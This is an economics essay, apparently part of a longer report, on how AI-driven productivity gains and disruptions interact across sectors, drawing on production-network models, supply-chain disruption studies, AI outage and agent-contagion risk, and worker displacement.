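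Worker mobility weakens the interaction between complements but does not reverse it. If productivity doubles in law, some lawyers move to banking and ease the shortage there. On a logarithmic scale, mobility multiplies the second-order term by the elasticity of substitution, so the term falls to half its size at an elasticity of 0.5 and to a tenth at 0.1. Total gains therefore stay close to Hulten's sum if workers can move to the bottleneck, even when people use the sectors' products in nearly fixed proportions.

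The conclusion reverses when the elasticity is 3 and workers can move between sectors. Workers move to the more productive sector, so a second improvement adds less than the first. Each sector is also a fallback for the other, so losing both does more harm than the two separate losses added together, as with the factory that can run on either of two suppliers.

An elasticity of exactly 1 is the Cobb–Douglas case, which many economic models assume because it simplifies the algebra. Spending shares never change in this case, so Hulten's sum is exact on a logarithmic scale. The +0.17 in the table comes only from compounding, since 1.41 times 1.41 is about 2. The choice of scale matters most in the fourth row, where the interaction is slightly positive when measured as a difference but negative when measured as a ratio.

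Most of the evidence puts whole sectors in the upper rows. Baqaee and Farhi use published estimates to set the elasticity of substitution at 0.9 for consumers choosing between sectors' products, 0.5 for firms choosing between labour and purchased inputs, and almost zero between one purchased input and another. But firms within a sector are mostly substitutes. Two banks that automate together take customers from each other, so a study of competing firms could find a harmful interaction even if the interaction between banking and law is beneficial in the same economy.

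### A third sector as the bottleneck

Purchases between sectors can change the sign as well. When workers move freely, Baqaee and Farhi's formula for the interaction is

$$\frac{\partial \lambda_i}{\partial \log A_j} = \sum_k (\theta_k - 1)\, \lambda_k \, \text{Cov}_k(\Psi_i, \Psi_j),$$

where k runs over every buyer, including households, and θₖ is that buyer's elasticity of substitution. Ψᵢ measures how heavily each of the buyer's inputs relies on sector i, directly or through suppliers. The covariance is positive if the inputs that rely on i also tend to be the ones that rely on j.

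For example, a bank buys law and software as separate inputs, so the covariance is negative. If the bank's elasticity is below one, it contributes a beneficial interaction. Households, however, choose between banking, which relies on both law and software, and something like home care, which relies on neither, so the covariance is positive. If households don't readily swap banking for care, they contribute a harmful interaction. Cheaper law makes banking cheaper, so households spend a larger share of their money on care, and an improvement in software then matters less.

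Improving two complementary sectors together can raise output by less than the sum of their separate gains if a third sector holds both back. Suppose banks combine law and software with an elasticity of substitution of 1, households combine banking and care with an elasticity of 0.5, and workers cannot move between sectors. A tenfold productivity gain in either law or software alone raises output from 1 to 1.52. Tenfold gains in both raise it to 1.82. The joint gain is 0.82, compared with 1.04 for the two separate gains added together, because care hasn't improved and increasingly limits output. Complementarity is a good argument for automating law and software together only if each is the other's bottleneck. When a third sector is the bottleneck for both, improving that sector produces larger gains.

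The scarce input can be something other than a sector in the national accounts. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), it is people's capacity to check what AI systems produce. If a bank and a law firm both need experienced lawyers to approve AI-drafted contracts, automation at each firm leaves fewer of those lawyers available to the other.

Most of these complications do not arise if every sector becomes more productive at the same rate. No sector then becomes a bottleneck, and Hulten's sum can be wrong only if the ratio of total sales to GDP changes. If labour and purchased inputs are complements, meaning that firms cannot easily replace one with the other, this ratio falls as productivity rises, and the joint gain is a little below Hulten's prediction on a logarithmic scale.

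### Oil shocks, business cycles and Baumol's cost disease

Baqaee and Farhi estimated the size of these effects in three settings. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, they calculated that world crude production fell 13% below trend between 1973 and 1980. Oil sales were 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. But buyers could not do without oil, and by 1979 they were spending 7.6% of GDP on it. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, raises the loss to 0.61%, almost three times as much.

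This is strong evidence that a fixed weight can mislead, though it concerns a single sector. The calculation also uses oil's weight after the shock, which a forecaster in 1972 would have had to predict from elasticities.

To study business cycles, they built a model from US data on 88 sectors, excluding government, and gave each sector random productivity shocks as large as those it experienced between 1960 and 2005. With shocks over four years and workers who cannot move between sectors, average output is 1.3% lower than in a Cobb–Douglas economy with the same shocks. Deep recessions become more common than equally large booms. A severe shock to oil and gas reduces output far more than the same shock to retail trade, although the two sectors have similar sales, because almost every sector uses oil and few resources could move into producing more of it.

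Domar weights varied over four-year periods by about 0.27 on Baqaee and Farhi's measure. The model nearly matches this if workers cannot move (0.267), but gives only 0.176 if they move freely. The first two rows of the table may therefore describe different periods, with workers unable to move at first and mobile later. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison assumes that only productivity changes the weights.

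The shocks in these simulations were independent because productivity growth in different sectors had historically been almost uncorrelated, though AI could change that. The finding that complementarity makes bad shocks worse therefore doesn't show that simultaneous shocks amplify one another. In the law and banking example, halving one sector causes a loss of 0.33, more than the 0.29 that Hulten's theorem predicts, but halving both causes exactly the predicted loss.

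The third setting is long-run growth. Between 1948 and 2014, US total factor productivity grew by 68%. If each sector had kept its 1948 weight, the sectors' own productivity gains would have added up to about 87%. The shortfall of around 20 percentage points is a measure of Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors that improve quickly become cheaper, spending shifts to those that improve slowly, and the slow sectors increasingly determine overall growth. Some of the shift may have happened because people buy different things as they get richer, and the calculation doesn't separate the two causes. Either way, if the same productivity growth had been spread evenly across sectors, there would have been no such loss through relative prices.

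### What multi-sector studies of AI predict

Several economists have used models with many sectors to forecast AI's economic effects. Their forecasts differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how the sectors are linked.

Much of the difference between estimates of AI's effect on productivity comes from the assumed size of the shock. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. They calculate each industry's gain from the improvement on tasks that AI can help with, the share of such tasks in the industry's work and the adoption rate. Doubling the adoption rate in such a calculation roughly doubles the projected gain. The seven experimental and quasi-experimental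 studies reviewed in their supplemental appendix found an average improvement of 37% on tasks that AI can help with. An earlier OECD paper by the same economists, *Miracle or Myth?*, used the same approach and estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

A country's gains from AI also depend on its industry mix. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) project that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors and adopt AI quickly. The projected gains in several other G7 countries are up to half as large.

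In the 65-industry study, AI helps knowledge-intensive services most and manual work least, a pattern that should cause Baumol's disease. The study finds that the effect stays small if consumers can substitute between sectors easily enough or if workers and capital can move freely. This agrees with the law and banking example, where both conditions brought output closer to Hulten's prediction. The reassuring result therefore depends on mobility, which might fail in the first years of rapid automation.

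Estimates also differ in how they treat investment. When AI makes production more profitable, firms build more offices, machines and data centres, and GDP rises by more than total factor productivity does. *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) models this effect for Finland. With adoption close to Acemoglu's assumptions, AI adds 0.14 percentage points a year to GDP growth, twice Acemoglu's 0.07. With wider adoption, it adds 0.44. Labour productivity in the model grows 1.75 to 1.94 times as fast as total factor productivity, whereas Acemoglu and the OECD economists assumed a ratio of 1.5.

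Purchases between sectors also add to Kuusi's totals, because a gain in one sector lowers costs in the others. But intermediate production in the model is Cobb–Douglas, which keeps each input's share of costs constant. The supply links therefore increase each sector's gain, but the gains don't amplify one another on a logarithmic scale. Kuusi still finds that AI could ease Baumol's disease, because services have been slow to improve and now have much to gain.

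Investment has an even larger role in Lennox and Dixon's model of Australia. It is a computable general-equilibrium model, which solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once, and it covers 45 industries and 97 occupations. For each task, firms choose the cheapest of three methods: a worker alone, a worker with AI, or AI and equipment with no worker. In the long run, taken to be about two decades, workers use AI on 46.7% of the tasks that people originally did, and AI and equipment do 9.1% without a worker. GDP rises by 29.8%, or about 1.3% a year, but only a third of that comes directly from more productive tasks. Consumption, which is a better measure of how much better off people will be, rises by only 16.2% because much of the extra output goes into equipment.

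Industries in the model buy supplies in fixed proportions. In sensitivity tests, varying the usual elasticities within plausible ranges changes the totals only modestly, while assuming that AI is exceptionally good at a larger minority of tasks roughly doubles the gain in GDP. So in this model, uncertainty about what AI can do matters more than uncertainty about how easily buyers switch between products. The model fixes the total supply of labour and has no unemployment, so it cannot show what would happen if displaced workers failed to find new jobs.

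*The macroeconomic implications of the Gen-AI economy* (Guerron Quintana, Mikami and Nosal, 2024) gets a large effect in a different way. It divides the US economy into AI-intensive services, other services and manufacturing. AI-intensive services are only 14% of the economy, yet a 10% rise in their productivity raises GDP by 6% within ten years and by around 8% eventually. Firms in the model must spend on marketing to find customers, and AI makes marketing cheaper for all of them. If the search for customers is removed from the model, the eventual gain falls to about 4%, and if purchases between sectors are removed as well, it falls to 0.9%. Hulten's theorem misses the marketing channel because it assumes that buyers and sellers find one another at no cost. The real size of this channel is hard to say, because the result depends on how the model turns marketing into sales.

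None of these studies reports an interaction effect as defined here. Guerron Quintana and colleagues improve only one sector, and the other studies change all sectors together. Running the sector changes separately and then together could measure the effect, as it could for Dueñas and Mandel's model. In the Finnish model, the effect would mostly reflect compounding and investment. In the 65-industry model, it would depend on the same elasticity and mobility assumptions as the Baumol effect.

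### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes complementarity furthest. It treats every task in production as essential and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so output depends heavily on the tasks done worst. Economists call these tasks weak links. The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

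Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Those tasks stop limiting output, but the rest still do. Output rises by the factor

$$\left( \frac{1}{1-s} \right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)},$$

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, and by 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at about a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

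The formula also gives interaction effects. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in one third of the economy raises output by 19%, while infinite productivity in two thirds raises it by 60%, more than three times as much. Automating 95% of the economy multiplies output by 3.6, and automating all of it removes the limit on output. Most of the benefit comes from the last tasks to be automated, so a forecast based on the first sectors to adopt AI would greatly underestimate how much full automation could raise output.

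Computers are the best historical evidence for weak links. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that a desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of US business income paid for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously, as expected if the elasticity of substitution is below one. They also cite a review of many studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3.

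To forecast growth, they let automation speed up research, which produces better machines and so more automation. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In that scenario income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is a property of the equations and means that growth becomes faster than the model can describe.)

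The historical estimates behind the slower scenario are fragile. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction machines did in each decade, from which they infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool estimated, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points. The basic argument about bottlenecks still holds, but the dates are much less certain.

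Critics mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. The disagreement is narrower than the forecasts suggest, since Jones and Tonetti's model also leads to explosive growth once machines can do every task. The history of computing doesn't settle the dispute, because faster computers were no better at negotiating a contract or deciding which calculation to run, whereas AI systems are taking over tasks that used to be the bottleneck.

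Another weakness of the figure for cognitive work is that it assumes "nothing else changes", which leaves the displaced workers idle. Suppose they are half the workforce and all move to the remaining human tasks, where they are as productive as the people already there. Labour on those tasks doubles, and with σ still at 0.3, GDP rises by about 48% instead of 19%. Much of the gain from automating cognitive work therefore depends on whether, and how quickly, programmers and paralegals can become nurses and electricians.

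Weak links may also make an automated economy easier to damage. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but could bring the risks forward, because breaking one link can do great damage. Someone who uses AI to hack the financial system could disrupt the sectors that rely on it without attacking each one.

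## Supply-chain disruption and shared dependence on AI suppliers

In production-network models, an economy has time for prices to move, buyers to switch products and workers to change jobs. When a factory burns down or a computing centre fails, customers may have only days or hours, too little time to replace what is missing. Economists who study disasters therefore use models in which firms work from inventories, orders and simple rules.

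Supply-chain disruption models only partly fit AI, because they trace the effects of missing inputs, not of cheaper production. They are useful for studying both disruption while firms switch from people to AI and the failure of an AI service that many sectors rely on.

### One day in a dynamic input-output model

*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) models 55 British industries day by day. In an invented example of how its rules work, carmakers and builders each use 100 units of steel a day and keep five days' supply (500 units) in stock. Each car takes one unit. Then a fire halves the steel industry's output, from 200 units a day to 100.

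The day starts with orders. A carmaker orders enough steel to meet yesterday's demand for cars, plus a fraction of any shortfall in its stock:

$$\text{order} = A\,d + \frac{S^{*} - S}{\tau},$$

where A is steel per car, d is demand for cars, S is the stock and S* is the target. Pichler and colleagues set τ to 10, so firms try to make up a tenth of the shortfall each day. On the first day stocks are full, and carmakers and builders order 100 units each.

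Next, each industry produces as much as it can:

$$x = \min\left(\text{capacity},\ S/A,\ d\right).$$

An industry's output is limited by its capacity, its supply of inputs or its orders, whichever is smallest. Capacity depends on how many workers the industry has. If carmakers have enough workers to make 100 cars, steel for 500 and orders for 100, they make 100.

Carmakers and builders each order 100 units of steel, but steelmakers have only 100 to deliver. They ration in proportion to orders, so each customer gets 50. The carmakers' stock of steel falls to 450 units, and the next day they order 105. Builders do the same, so neither gets more steel by ordering more.

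Car output stays at 100 for nine days. On the tenth, carmakers start with only 50 units of steel, and output halves. They have more workers than they can use, and in the model they lay off a fifteenth of the surplus each day. When steel returns, they hire a thirtieth of the workers they still need each day, so the recovery is slower than the decline.

The stock acts as a buffer, but two disruptions that would be harmless separately can still be harmful together. If the fire cuts steel output for eight days, no car production is lost. But steelmakers have no spare capacity to rebuild their customers' stocks afterwards, so a second eight-day disruption reduces car production by at least 400, and the interaction effect accounts for all of that loss.

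Overlapping shocks can also offset each other. Mandel and Veetil (2026), in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, studied random productivity changes that arrive before firms have adjusted to earlier ones. In their simulated US network, growth swings about a tenth as much as it would if the economy fully adjusted each time. Their model has no inventories, and they point out that models with inventories have produced amplification instead. The offsetting also depends on good and bad shocks arriving at random, whereas a failure at a shared AI supplier hurts all its customers at once.

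Pichler and colleagues' model keeps prices fixed. In *An Agent-Based Extension to Sector-Wise Input-Output Recovery Models*, Hurt, Thurner and Klimek (2025) fitted a model in which both prices and quantities can change to input-output tables for 43 countries. Most sectors adjusted quantities more than prices, though makers of machinery and electrical equipment tended to adjust prices more. The researchers used yearly data and treated every change as a response to demand, so their results give only rough support for assuming that prices stay fixed over a few days.

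### Which inputs a firm can do without

The basic input-output model treats every input as essential, so steelworks in the model stop when restaurants close, because steel companies buy canteen meals. Pichler and colleagues avoided this by asking industry analysts whether production could continue for two months without each input. The analysts could rate an input as critical, "important" or non-critical, with "important" as the middle rating.

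The table applies five possible rules to an invented industry with no spare stock. The industry spends 50% of its purchasing budget on a critical input, 30% on an important one and 20% on a non-critical one. Each entry is the industry's output, as a percentage of normal, after one input runs out.

| Rule | Critical input gone | Important input gone | Non-critical input gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input is essential | 0 | 0 | 0 |
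| Critical and important inputs are essential | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Losing an important input halves output | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Only critical inputs are essential | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Inputs replace one another freely | 50 | 70 | 80 |

The rule also determines how losses combine. If a carmaker that makes 100 cars a day needs both steel and glass, losing half its steel cuts output by 50 cars a day, and losing 40% of its glass cuts it by 40. Losing both cuts output by 50, not 90, because the carmaker still has enough glass for the cars its remaining steel can make. If inputs can freely replace one another, the losses add up. The combined loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses only when there is a backup, as with the factory that can run on either of two suppliers.

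In the model of Britain, the choice of rule matters most when shocks are severe. Under the second-harshest of six lockdown scenarios, output falls by about 50% if every input is treated as essential. If inputs can be replaced freely, the fall is five or six percentage points smaller than the real one. The three rules based on the analysts' ratings come closer to the real fall.

Small industries can then have large effects. When only important inputs are half-essential, an 80% cut in the capacity of the repair and installation industry halves modelled national output within a month, although the industry is less than 0.5% of the economy. The same cut to "other services", which is 3% of the economy, lowers output by 6%. Britain would probably find a way around a shortage of repairs before it lost half its output, so the first figure suggests that the rule for inputs overstates the damage.

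### Evidence from natural disasters

Natural disasters can be used to test whether disruption spreads from suppliers to customers, because which suppliers they strike is unrelated to how well the customers are doing. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, used about 30 years of major US disasters. They identified supply links from the large customers that listed companies have to disclose, then compared firms whose suppliers were in the disaster area with firms whose suppliers were not. A disaster that hit a supplier lowered the customer's sales growth by two to three percentage points.

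The losses were concentrated where the supplier made an input specific to its customers, such as a specialised component. The customer's other suppliers also lost sales, although no disaster had hit them. A model with essential inputs predicts this, because a carmaker without steel stops buying glass. If firms could replace inputs freely, the other suppliers should have gained sales.

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) examines the 2011 earthquake using data on the suppliers and customers of many Japanese firms. Sales growth fell among the customers and suppliers of firms in the disaster area, and among firms one link further away in the supply network. Using a production-network model, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year, even though the worst-hit prefectures produced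 less than 5% of the country's output.

Both studies are good evidence that losses spread along supply links, but they don't measure an interaction between sectors, because neither compares a disaster that hit two sectors with separate disasters that each hit only one.

### Forecasts checked against outcomes

The pandemic shut down many sectors at once. *Simultaneous supply and demand constraints in input-output networks* (2021) applied some standard input-output methods to Germany, Italy and Spain and got infeasible results because supply and demand had both fallen.

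Pichler and colleagues forecast Britain's economy much more accurately. On 21 May 2020 they predicted that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1%. The median forecast by other institutions and financial firms was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%.

They later reran the model with 30 combinations of shocks and input rules to check whether its accuracy had been luck. The size of the assumed shocks usually affected the results more than the input rule did. The original shocks used Italy's list of essential industries, although Britain had ordered far fewer industries to close. The list still suited Britain because many firms there closed voluntarily. A milder shock with stricter input rules could have given a similar total, so the accurate total is weak evidence that the model's supply links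 were right.

Results for individual industries are more informative. The original forecast was off by about 14 percentage points for the average industry. Even a version chosen with hindsight estimated carmaking at 63% of its normal level, when the real figure was just above 20%, and air transport at about 50%, when it was 3%. But the model correctly distinguished public administration, which barely shrank, from a group of scientific and technical services that fell to about 75% of normal. Hardly any workers in either were kept from working, so a model without supply links would have missed that the technical services shrank because other firms stopped buying from them.

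The forecast also started from a known event, a lockdown that had begun two months earlier, and data on jobs already indicated who could work from home. Someone forecasting the effects of AI has to guess the shock as well as how it spreads.

Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, tested how much a single input-output table can predict. The model is agent-based, meaning it simulates individual workers (about 2,000) and firms (about 340), and firms can start up or go bankrupt. Its input is a European table of 64 sectors for one year. It runs for twelve simulated months and predicts the next year's growth.

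The model's growth forecasts for Austria between 2011 and 2019 had an average error of 1.22 percentage points, compared with 0.79 for the International Monetary Fund's. In the five years that Jaraiz classes as normal, the model's error was only 0.42 points, but guessing 2% growth every year would have given 0.54. The model overestimated German growth in all nine years, by 3.7 points on average. In a simulation of the pandemic in Austria, GDP fell by 4.6% in the first year, compared with an actual fall of 6.6%. The model reproduced about two thirds of the fall, but Jaraiz already knew the nature of the shock. The simulation is a better test of how losses spread than the growth forecasts, but it covers only one case.

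Researchers have also done little statistical fitting of most models of this kind. Hamid, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *A differentiable model of supply-chain shocks*, note that well-known studies of the Japanese earthquake, the British lockdown and a cut-off of Russian gas only tried different parameter values. Their method estimates inventory levels for 1,000 firms far faster than a simple search, though so far only with synthetic data.

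### What sector averages hide

A sector can look safe because most of its firms are easy to replace, even if one of them is not. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021) used tax records of sales between firms to reconstruct a network of 91,595 Hungarian companies, then scored the systemic risk of each one.

To score a firm, they remove it from the network and calculate how much its customers can still produce, then how much the customers' customers can produce, and so on until nothing changes. A separate calculation follows lost orders back to suppliers. Each firm in the network keeps the lower of its two results. The score is the share of total output lost:

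$$\text{ESRI}_i = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l}\,(1 - h_j),$$

where sⱼ is firm j's sales and hⱼ is the fraction of its output that survives after firm i fails. Customers find it easier to replace a supplier with a small share of its market. The score otherwise assumes that nobody takes over the failed firm's business, so it is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

In 2017, 32 companies had scores of about 23%, while 99.8% of companies had scores below 1%. Company size was a poor predictor of the highest scores. About two thirds of the 32 depended so heavily on one another that if any of them failed, the rest stopped. The others, some of them small, had high scores only because they supplied this group. Twelve of the 32 had not been in the top group a year earlier.

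Diem and colleagues then compared three shocks to the 69 firms that make electronic components. Each shock cut the sector's activity by 18%, so an input-output table would not distinguish them. One spread the cut evenly, one closed a single firm, and one cut another firm's activity by 59%, and their effects on other sectors differed greatly. Two component makers picked at random have a 56% chance of sharing no supplying sector and an 85% chance of sharing no customer sector. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023), which used a larger Hungarian network of 243,399 firms, found that sector tables gave errors of up to 37% in estimated losses from a pandemic shock.

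The method suits AI suppliers well, but its published settings understate their importance. Diem and colleagues treated only physical goods as essential, and only for firms that make physical things. A bank that spent 1% of its purchasing budget on AI would lose at most about 1% of its output in an outage, even if it could not approve a loan without the service. AI companies would get low scores because of an assumption made before many firms relied on them. The scores are also calculated by removing one firm at a time, and the two calculations don't affect each other, so they cannot reveal an interaction.

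### Supply networks near a cliff

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, explain how a small increase in disruption can cause a very large loss. In a simplified version of their model, every firm needs m kinds of input and has n possible suppliers of each. Each supply relationship works with probability x. The share of firms able to produce, r, then satisfies

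$$r = \left[1 - (1 - xr)^n\right]^m.$$

A supplier delivers only if the relationship works and the supplier can itself produce, which has probability xr. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of n suppliers delivers, and the firm needs this for all m inputs. With two suppliers per input, the results are as follows.

| Relationships that work | Firms producing, one input needed | Firms producing, two inputs needed |
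|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.7% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% |
| 87% | 98% | 93% |
| 85% | 97% | 86% |
| 84% | 96% | 0% |

When firms need only one input, production declines smoothly as supply relationships become less reliable, but when they need two, it collapses once reliability falls just below 84.4%, because each firm that stops makes its customers more likely to stop. If relationships work 90% of the time and a disruption in one sector lowers this by three percentage points, production falls from 97% to 93%. The same disruption in a second sector would do equal damage alone, but together the two lower reliability to 84% and production stops. The combined loss is almost 90 percentage points larger than the sum of the two separate losses.

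A real economy would not fall to zero, because the formula describes a very large network in which every firm needs both inputs and no firm holds inventories. The point of collapse still matters because Elliott, Golub and Leduc show that firms' own investment choices can bring them close to it. Each firm pays to make its own supplies more reliable but ignores the benefit to its customers (an externality). In networks of intermediate productivity, firms stop investing in reliability close to the point of collapse, while more productive networks stay away from it.

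### Changing over to AI

A law firm that replaces its contract reviewers with an AI system may work more slowly for a few weeks while staff learn the system and correct its mistakes. In a dynamic input-output model, this slowdown is a temporary cut in capacity. If two sectors automate at the same time, the combined effect depends on how customers use the two sectors' outputs.

Suppose a bank needs both legal advice and software, and each supplier runs at 80% of capacity for four weeks during its changeover. The bank loses 20% of its output for four weeks if they change over together, but for eight weeks if they take turns. Taking turns is better for two law firms that can cover for each other, since the bank can move its work to whichever one is running normally. So changeovers do less damage when firms within a sector take turns but sectors whose products customers need together change over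 at the same time.

This assumes that each changeover takes four weeks, whether law firms and software companies switch together or in turn. Switching together could take longer if they compete for the same engineers. In the example, switching in turn would be better for the bank only if switching together took more than eight weeks.

### When an AI service fails

Stocks give less protection against an outage at an AI supplier than against a fire or an earthquake. A carmaker can keep five days of steel, but a bank cannot store answers to questions that customers haven't asked yet. Service firms generally hold much smaller stocks than manufacturers, so they depend more on spare staff, second suppliers and work that can wait. A bank may be able to delay processing loan applications until the evening, but it can't delay card payments.

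An AI outage can enter the model as a missing input or as missing labour. If AI does 40% of a bank's work and the tasks are separate, the bank loses 40% of its capacity, but if every loan passes through one AI step, the bank can't lend at all. The analysts' survey could show which description fits each industry, but it would need to ask whether production can continue for two days without AI, rather than two months.

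In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) sorts a firm's AI systems in a similar way. A system is substitutable if another provider could take over in time, degradable if the firm could fall back on staff or simple rules, and irreducible if the service stops without it. Shelby's main warning is that a fallback can exist only on paper. For example, a bank may list its call centre as the backup for an AI assistant, then shrink the call centre through a series of cuts that each look reasonable because the assistant is working well.

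A backup with enough capacity for one sector may also be too small for two at once. Suppose a second AI provider has spare capacity for 100 units of work, and law and banking each need 80. Either sector could switch to it without loss, but if both lose their usual provider on the same day, 60 units of work go undone. A firm that tests its backup while no one else needs it will not discover this. Shelby notes that individual firms cannot see how many others depend on the same provider, and that Britain has a regime for supervising "critical third parties" partly for this reason.

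Outages are easy to notice, but Shelby argues that AI more typically fails gradually, as when a provider changes a model and its answers get worse but still arrive on time and in the right format. Disaster models measure the quantity of firms' output, not its quality, so they would record no loss until customers or regulators found the errors. Shelby makes a conceptual argument and gives no data on how often this happens.

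### Common exposure and contagion between AI systems

Two banks can fail on the same day because they use the same AI model (common exposure) or because one bank's failed system sends bad data to the other (contagion). The two causes need different remedies, but outsiders often can't tell which one occurred, as when three AI services went down together in September 2026.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse both for large groups of AI agents, systems that take actions instead of only producing text. For common exposure, they show that adding more agents does not spread the risk if all of them rest on one foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath many products. As with the shared system in law and banking, the average loss stays the same but falls on fewer days. If each agent loses $100 on one day in a hundred, a very large group with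 independent failures loses about $1 per agent every day, while a group that fails together loses an average of $20 per agent on the worst 5% of days. (Similar models that trade alike in financial markets are one example.)

Contagion has a threshold. If each agent is linked to c others on average, and a failure crosses each link with probability q, then one failure directly causes about β = cq more. When β is below 1, the chain dies out. When it is above 1, a failure may reach a share S of the whole group, where

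$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}.$$

At β = 0.9, S is zero. It is 18% at 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2.

Because of the threshold, sectors that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and studying each one alone would miss the risk. Suppose a failed agent in law causes 0.8 further failures in law on average, and the same is true in banking. If only one sector uses agents, a failure affects five of them on average, including the first. If both do, and each failure also causes 0.4 failures in the other sector, β rises to 1.2. A single failure then has about a 31% chance of spreading to about 31% of all the agents in both sectors.

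Using different models in different firms reduces common exposure, and also reduces contagion if a fault in one model does not affect another. But Nagaraj and Lee show that agents built on entirely different models can still fail together if they copy one another more under stress. Dividing agents into isolated groups limits contagion. With β at 1.5, four equal groups hold an outbreak to about 15% of agents instead of 58%, provided it starts in only one group. A faulty update to a shared model could start outbreaks in all four groups at once, and isolating the groups would not contain them.

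Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and describe calibration as an unsolved problem. The threshold is a reason to measure the links between sectors' AI systems, but there is no evidence yet to show which side of it real systems are on.

### Whether AI could make supply chains sturdier

AI could also reduce these risks by predicting shortages, managing stocks and finding replacements. In the steel example, ordering faster helps less than finding replacements. If carmakers react to the shortage faster than builders, they get a larger share of the 100 units, but the total stays the same. Finding another material or an idle steelmaker abroad increases what the economy can produce. In the models, this changes steel from a critical input to an important one.

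Diem and colleagues point out that most companies know their direct suppliers but not the firms further up the supply chain. They also note that a second source for what a few small suppliers provide could remove much of the risk those suppliers pose. An AI system that mapped the links between firms would make such suppliers easier to find.

But firms may use better forecasts to cut costs instead of improving safety. Diem and colleagues observe that companies have usually become more efficient by holding less stock and using fewer suppliers. If carmakers respond to better forecasts by keeping two days' steel instead of five, the fire halves their output on the fourth day instead of the tenth. If the system that finds replacement suppliers runs on the AI service that has failed, it will also be unavailable when the carmakers need it.

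## When the jobs that displaced workers would move to are automated too

Displaced workers can face the same problem as firms that share a backup AI provider, because there may be enough vacancies for one sector's workers but not for two. Suppose ten vacancies are open to people from either law or banking, and automating either sector displaces eight workers. If only one sector automates, all eight find new jobs, but if both do, sixteen people compete for ten jobs and six stay unemployed. Automating either sector alone causes no unemployment, so the interaction effect accounts for all six.

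In general,

$$U = \max(0,\ D_L + D_B - V),$$

where U is the number left unemployed, D_L and D_B are the numbers displaced from law and banking, and V is the number of vacancies open to both groups. The interaction in this formula is never beneficial, and it can't exceed V. If each sector displaced 30 workers, automating one would leave 20 unemployed and automating both would leave 50. Sector-by-sector estimates would then miss 10 of the 50. With eight displaced from each sector they miss everyone, so separate studies mislead most when each sector's job losses look manageable.

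Banks could lay nobody off and still eliminate the jobs that displaced workers would move to. Suppose all ten vacancies are in banks' compliance departments, and the banks automate the work instead of hiring. The eight people displaced from law then have no vacancies to fill.

Automation can also create the jobs that displaced workers need. Suppose there are no vacancies at first, and automating law alone leaves eight people unemployed. If banking is automated too, and its lower prices attract so many customers that banks open eight jobs suitable for people from law, no one is left unemployed.

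### Spreading the displacement over two years

Suppose law displaces its eight workers in the first year, and banking displaces its eight in the same year or the next. There are ten vacancies in the first year, and either ten new ones or none in the second.

| Banking automates in | New vacancies in year two | Unemployed after year one | Unemployed after year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 0 | 6 | 6 |
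| Year one | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Year two | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Year two | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Delaying automation in banking removes the interaction only if vacancies renew; otherwise, it just postpones the unemployment. Six new vacancies would be enough, since two are left over from the first year. If both sectors automate at once and vacancies renew, the six people without work find jobs a year later, so the delay would spare them only a year of unemployment.

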